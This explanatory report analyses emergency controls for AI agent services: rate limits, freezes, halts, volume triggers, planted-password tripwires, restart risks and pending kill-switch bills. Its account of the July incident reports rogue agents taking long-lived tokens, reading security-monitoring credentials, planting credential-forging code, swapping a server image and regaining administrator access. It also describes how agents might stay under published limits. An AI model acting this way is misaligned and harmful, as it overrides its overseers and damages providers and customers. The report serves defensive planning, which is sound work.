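| Preserve logs | Seconds | Loss of evidence | Normal deletion dates | Delete the copies when the case closes |
| Slow new sessions | Seconds | Fast growth in the number of agents | New work starts late | Raise the rate in stages |
| Block one type of tool | Seconds, if the provider runs the tool | One kind of action | Every task that needs the tool | Unblock it and expect retries |
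| Freeze one customer or one model | Minutes | Calls from that customer or to that model | The customer's business, or every product built on the model | Issue new keys, check unfinished jobs |
| Halt all agents | Minutes | Further steps by any agent | Long tasks, some of them half done | Resume in batches |
| Halt all service | Minutes | Every model call | Everything that depends on the provider | Hours of staged recovery |

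Preserving logs takes little effort but is urgent. According to OpenAI's list of events, containers and storage that agents had created inside the company were deleted on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. The list doesn't include who deleted them. Logs should also be copied to a system that agents can't reach, because agents read secrets that day that included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

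Freezing a model is hard because a developer may be running many versions of it. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models behind the attack. Six days later they found another version still running, with too little traffic for any volume trigger to have flagged it.

### Slowing as the first automatic restriction

Limiting new sessions leaves existing work alone and can still change the course of an emergency. In the earlier growth example, a group of rogue agents added a third of its number every hour and lost a tenth. If the provider admits only a fraction f of new sessions, and rogue agents lose the same share as everyone else, the group grows at a rate of

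f/3 − 0.1 per hour.

| New sessions admitted | Growth per hour | What happens to the group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23% | Doubles every 3 hours |
| Half | 6.7% | Doubles every 10 hours |
| 30 percent | 0 | Stays the same size |
| A quarter | −1.7% | Halves every 42 hours |

The group would grow about 2.5-fold over four hours without the limit, and about 1.3-fold if the limit admitted half of new sessions. Staff would have more time to investigate, and the main effect on customers would be a longer wait for new jobs to start. The limit doesn't affect agents that are already running, so it is a poor defence against an attack that needs only a few agents.

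### What keeps running after a halt

An agent often acts by handing an instruction to another system. Suppose it tells a bank to pay a supplier at noon, and the bank's software puts the payment in a queue. If the provider halts the agent at 11:00, the bank still pays. An opinion article in Gulf News uses a similar payment to argue that an emergency response has to stop the agent and also check the effects of what it has done. Halting an agent that is changing customer records, for example, doesn't correct the changes it has already made.

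Halting the agents would not have removed several things the July attack left behind. On 9 July, agents obtained year-long access tokens for OpenAI's package server. They also left key material and code for forging credentials in the server's storage. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents running on a different model found that material and used it to regain administrator access.

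In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models, according to Gulf News. A provider can cut its own link by refusing calls, but only the customer or the tool operator can close most other routes.

Short-lived credentials would help, because a token that expires after an hour is useless the next day. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". But an expired token doesn't cancel a payment the bank has already accepted. A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its action is more useful for that, because the tool operator can still cancel whatever is waiting.

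### The 30-minute rule

According to OpenAI's August 2026 report, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its content monitor detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it pages them at any hour, and they can end the experiment at once. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers "within a short period of time".

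The notification and the decision could together take an hour. A group doubling every 54 minutes, as in the self-copying experiment, would slightly more than double in that time. In the five and a half hours between the alarm of 19 July and the first stopped runs, it would have grown 73-fold. The rule would be much faster than the July response, but too slow for an attack like the one that reportedly took 14 minutes.

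The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. This works for a content alarm, because staff can read the flagged text or actions. A volume alarm comes with only a number, so half an hour will often be too short to find the cause.

The earlier example had six false trips a year. If staff can explain four of them within 30 minutes, the other two become halts under OpenAI's rule, which makes 40 false halts for every real one.

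In a test environment, where false halts do little harm, the rule could apply to counts with almost no changes. If a count on a public service remains unexplained, the slowdown should stay in place while the investigation continues. If nobody answers the page, the system should slow new sessions and call a second team. If it halted everything instead, a broken paging service could cut off every customer.

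### What a false halt costs

Outages are the best available guide to how much disruption a pause would cause. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its video service Sora were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. According to OpenAI, a new monitoring service had overloaded the system that controls its servers, and engineers struggled to reach the controls they needed to remove it. A provider that adds a volume trigger should keep the counter and the off-switch on machines separate from the service, so that neither can fail with it.

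OpenAI's account gives no cost in money, so the following estimate combines the length of that outage with invented figures. A provider earns $5 million an hour, or about $44 billion a year. Customers get three times as much value from the service as they pay for it. After a four-hour halt they never make up 40 percent of the lost work. The cost is

$5 million × 4 hours × 3 × 0.4 = $24 million.

With 120 false halts for every real one, as in the earlier example, each real halt would have to prevent $2.9 billion of damage for halting to break even. Slowing is much cheaper. If the provider delays half of the work for half an hour and customers lose a tenth of the delayed work, a slowdown costs about $0.4 million by the same method.

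Averages leave out the worst cases. IT Brew points out that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that depend on it. An hour without a hospital's software could do more harm than a day without a marketing tool. A halt could also disable AI tools used to detect attacks. Hugging Face, for example, found the July intrusion with the help of an AI system that sorted its security records.

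A smaller halt at a single developer would also be expensive. Stopping all 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform for one hour would interrupt about $675,000 of work, at the earlier price of $22.50 per agent-hour. Most of that work could resume later, so the loss would probably be much smaller.

### China's market halt and the rush before a limit

In January 2016 China introduced a rule for halting its whole stock market, then suspended the rule after four trading days. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. The index fell through both limits on 4 January, the rule's first day. On 7 January it fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of the market opening and reached 7 percent within minutes of trading resuming, so shares traded for less than 15 minutes in total that day.

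One explanation is that investors hurried to sell before trading halted. Economists call this the magnet effect, because prices seem to be drawn toward the limit. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how it can arise in a mathematical model. In this model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares cannot reduce their risk during a halt, so they sell beforehand, which makes the halt more likely. But China's market was already falling that week, and investors were worried about the economy and about large shareholders being free to sell again, so the rule may not have caused most of the selling.

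Results from other markets differ. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that Taiwanese share prices accelerated as they neared the upper daily limit, with only weak evidence of the same near the lower one. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that, for single US shares, trading was calmer before a pause but prices were more volatile afterwards.

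The length of the lockout may explain part of the disagreement. China's second limit closed the market for the day, while a Spanish share that reached its limit went into an auction lasting about five minutes. Investors have much less reason to rush if they can trade again soon, which favors mild and brief restrictions.

AI customers could have a similar reason to hurry. Suppose a provider publishes a limit of 15 percent above forecast, and the count reaches 12 percent above. Companies that depend on the service might start tomorrow's jobs today, and if they bring forward work equal to 4 percent of the forecast, they will trip the limit. They could also start copies of those jobs at a second provider and raise the count there.

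AI customers have less reason than investors to fear losses from a pause, though. An investor who can't sell may see a holding lose value, while most AI customers lose only time, and one customer's calls don't make another's less valuable. A market pause also helps by giving buyers time to return, whereas a pause in AI services helps only if somebody uses it to find and remove the cause of the surge.

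Slowing activity weakens the incentive to rush because customers can still get work done. A provider could also publish what it does at each step but keep the exact limits secret. The secrecy would make it harder for customers to anticipate a halt and for rogue agents to stay just below the limit.

### Forcing a halt on purpose

An automatic halt lets anyone who can raise the count shut down the service. This might appeal to a competitor, an extortionist, or an attacker whose real target uses the provider's models for defence.

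On the public service with 5 million sessions, it would take 750,000 extra sessions to trip a limit of three standard deviations. If a session that does almost nothing costs five cents, an attacker could open that many for $37,500 and cause the $24 million loss estimated above. If the attacker used stolen keys, the keys' owners would pay. Counting spending instead of sessions would make the attack much more expensive, and so would giving new accounts very little weight in the total.

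Requiring a content monitor to confirm the alarm is only a partial defence, because the attacker can also choose what to write. Thousands of sessions discussing how to escape from a sandbox might trigger the monitor as well. A better second sign is one that an outsider cannot easily produce. OpenAI plans to add "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, which could include a planted password that no legitimate program would need to use. Other good signs include a report from a victim and data leaving a protected system.

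Staff should still take a suspicious flood seriously. It may be cover for something else, and an attacker who causes several false alarms in a week could lead them to ignore the next one.

### Restarting

A halt only delays some of the calls it blocks. Suppose a provider that normally answers 10,000 calls a second stops for an hour, and customers still want 60 percent of the 36 million missed calls. If its machines can answer 15,000 calls a second, it can use the spare 5,000 to clear the backlog of 21.6 million, which takes another 72 minutes. If the provider reopened to all customers at once, retries could easily overload it again.

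The provider should readmit customers in groups, starting with those that had nothing to do with the surge. Total calls will be well above normal during those 72 minutes, so the provider also has to change what the trigger measures. It could use a measure that the backlog affects less, such as the share of sessions with hundreds of tool invocations. Switching the trigger off would leave the service unmonitored when the original problem might return.

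An agent may repeat an action when it resumes. For example, if it stopped after sending a payment but before receiving the confirmation, it might send the payment again. If every attempt at the same payment carries the same ID, as suggested earlier for model calls, the bank can recognise the second one as a duplicate.

A restart can set off an attack. During the July incident, agents replaced a software image in the package server's storage with one they controlled. If OpenAI's test system had created or restarted a machine that used this image, it could have run the agents' code automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

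Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat restores the conditions that existed before. His circuit breakers for accidents would reset quickly, but resetting on a fixed timer would be dangerous after an attack. OpenAI restores models one workload at a time, with separate restrictions for each, and says it will specify who may pause activity and who may approve resuming it. Providers and customers also need to agree on who has this authority. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should have the final say when AI is part of business software.

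### What the bills and California's order require

Lawmakers have focused on ensuring that companies can stop their systems, and have written little about which measurements should trigger a stop.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from answering, end users' access, suspend a risky account or "use pattern", and shut the system down. Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, including throttling, disabling a capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The bill would apply these measures when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident, so they could begin before any harm.

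The secretary could order a shutdown later, after determining that an incident has occurred. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while it waited.

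The bill doesn't mention counts of calls, sessions or tool use. A volume alarm might help a company identify a risky use pattern, or be part of the evidence for a credible risk, but the bill neither requires nor rules out one. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, which is where the July breach began, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes. It therefore largely leaves out the environments where strict volume limits would be easiest to use.

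The Senate proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States and let the companies decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on 16 September Rand Paul blocked a request to fast-track the bill. He asked whether doctors would have to build such a switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

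California's order of 18 September gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, including a possible emergency shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The order itself doesn't require a shutoff. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill with a full-shutdown requirement.

A fourth measure, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

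| Measure | Latest reported status | Ability to stop | Condition for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee in late November 2026 | Required | Credible risk for graduated measures, a covered incident for an order |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Fast-track request blocked in September | Required | The company decides, as Kennedy describes it |
| California's order | Recommendations due by 16 November | Under study | Serious safety problems, in CBS News' description |
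| Frontier Act | Introduced in the House in July | Government may suspend or restrict development | Imminent catastrophic risk |

A statute should probably leave out the numbers, because limits on AI activity quickly go out of date. But a company could comply with the House bill by building a working off-switch without ever deciding when to use it. A regulator could address this by asking each company to write down its own triggers and show in drills that they work.

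### One surge, step by step

This invented example uses the public service from earlier, with 5 million sessions, 5,000 of them heavy (more than 300 tool calls). The number of heavy sessions has a standard deviation of 500. Thieves start running agents on keys stolen from 240 customers. Every agent runs a heavy session, and the number of agents doubles every hour. The table leaves out random variation.

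| Time | Rogue agents | Heavy sessions | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 1,200 | 6,200 | 2.4 | None |
| 03:00 | 2,400 | 7,400 | 4.8 | The system pages staff and preserves logs |
| 03:15 | 2,850 | 7,850 | 5.7 | The system halves the rate of new sessions on the accounts behind the rise |
| 03:40 | 3,300 | 8,300 | 6.6 | Staff freeze the 240 accounts |

At 03:00 the score passes three, which is enough for an alert. Staff find that the extra sessions come from 240 accounts, all sending calls from the same unfamiliar network. No launch or outage explains this, and the customers don't answer at that hour. After 15 minutes without an explanation, the slowdown begins automatically. It affects only those accounts, and the group now doubles every two hours instead of every hour.

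At 03:40 agents on two of the accounts try a planted password on one of the provider's own servers. This evidence doesn't depend on the count, and combined with the shared network it justifies freezing all 240 accounts. Total sessions have risen by less than 0.07 percent, and every other customer keeps working. Staff then cancel the stolen keys, ask tool operators to hold any pending instructions, and give the customers new keys once they have checked what the agents left behind.

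The slowdown made little difference in those 25 minutes, since the group would have reached about 3,800 agents without it. It would have mattered more if the second sign had taken longer to appear. By 09:15 there would have been about 23,000 rogue agents with the slowdown and 183,000 without it.

The same count could also have an innocent cause. A software company that runs one agent for 240 clients might have moved the clients' overnight jobs to a new cloud host. Nobody would have touched the planted password, and the response would have been limited to slowing the jobs until the company answered the phone, so they would have finished late.

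Halting all agents would require much more evidence, such as planted passwords being used from many unrelated groups of accounts, or rogue agents reappearing as fast as staff froze them. A person should decide whether to halt all agents or the whole service, because no provider has tested a rule for doing either against a real emergency.

With the earlier figures, six false trips a year would cost about $144 million if each caused a four-hour halt. If each trip instead caused a slowdown, and a halt followed only when the content monitor from the earlier example confirmed it, the slowdowns would cost about $2.3 million a year and the remaining false halts about $2.9 million.
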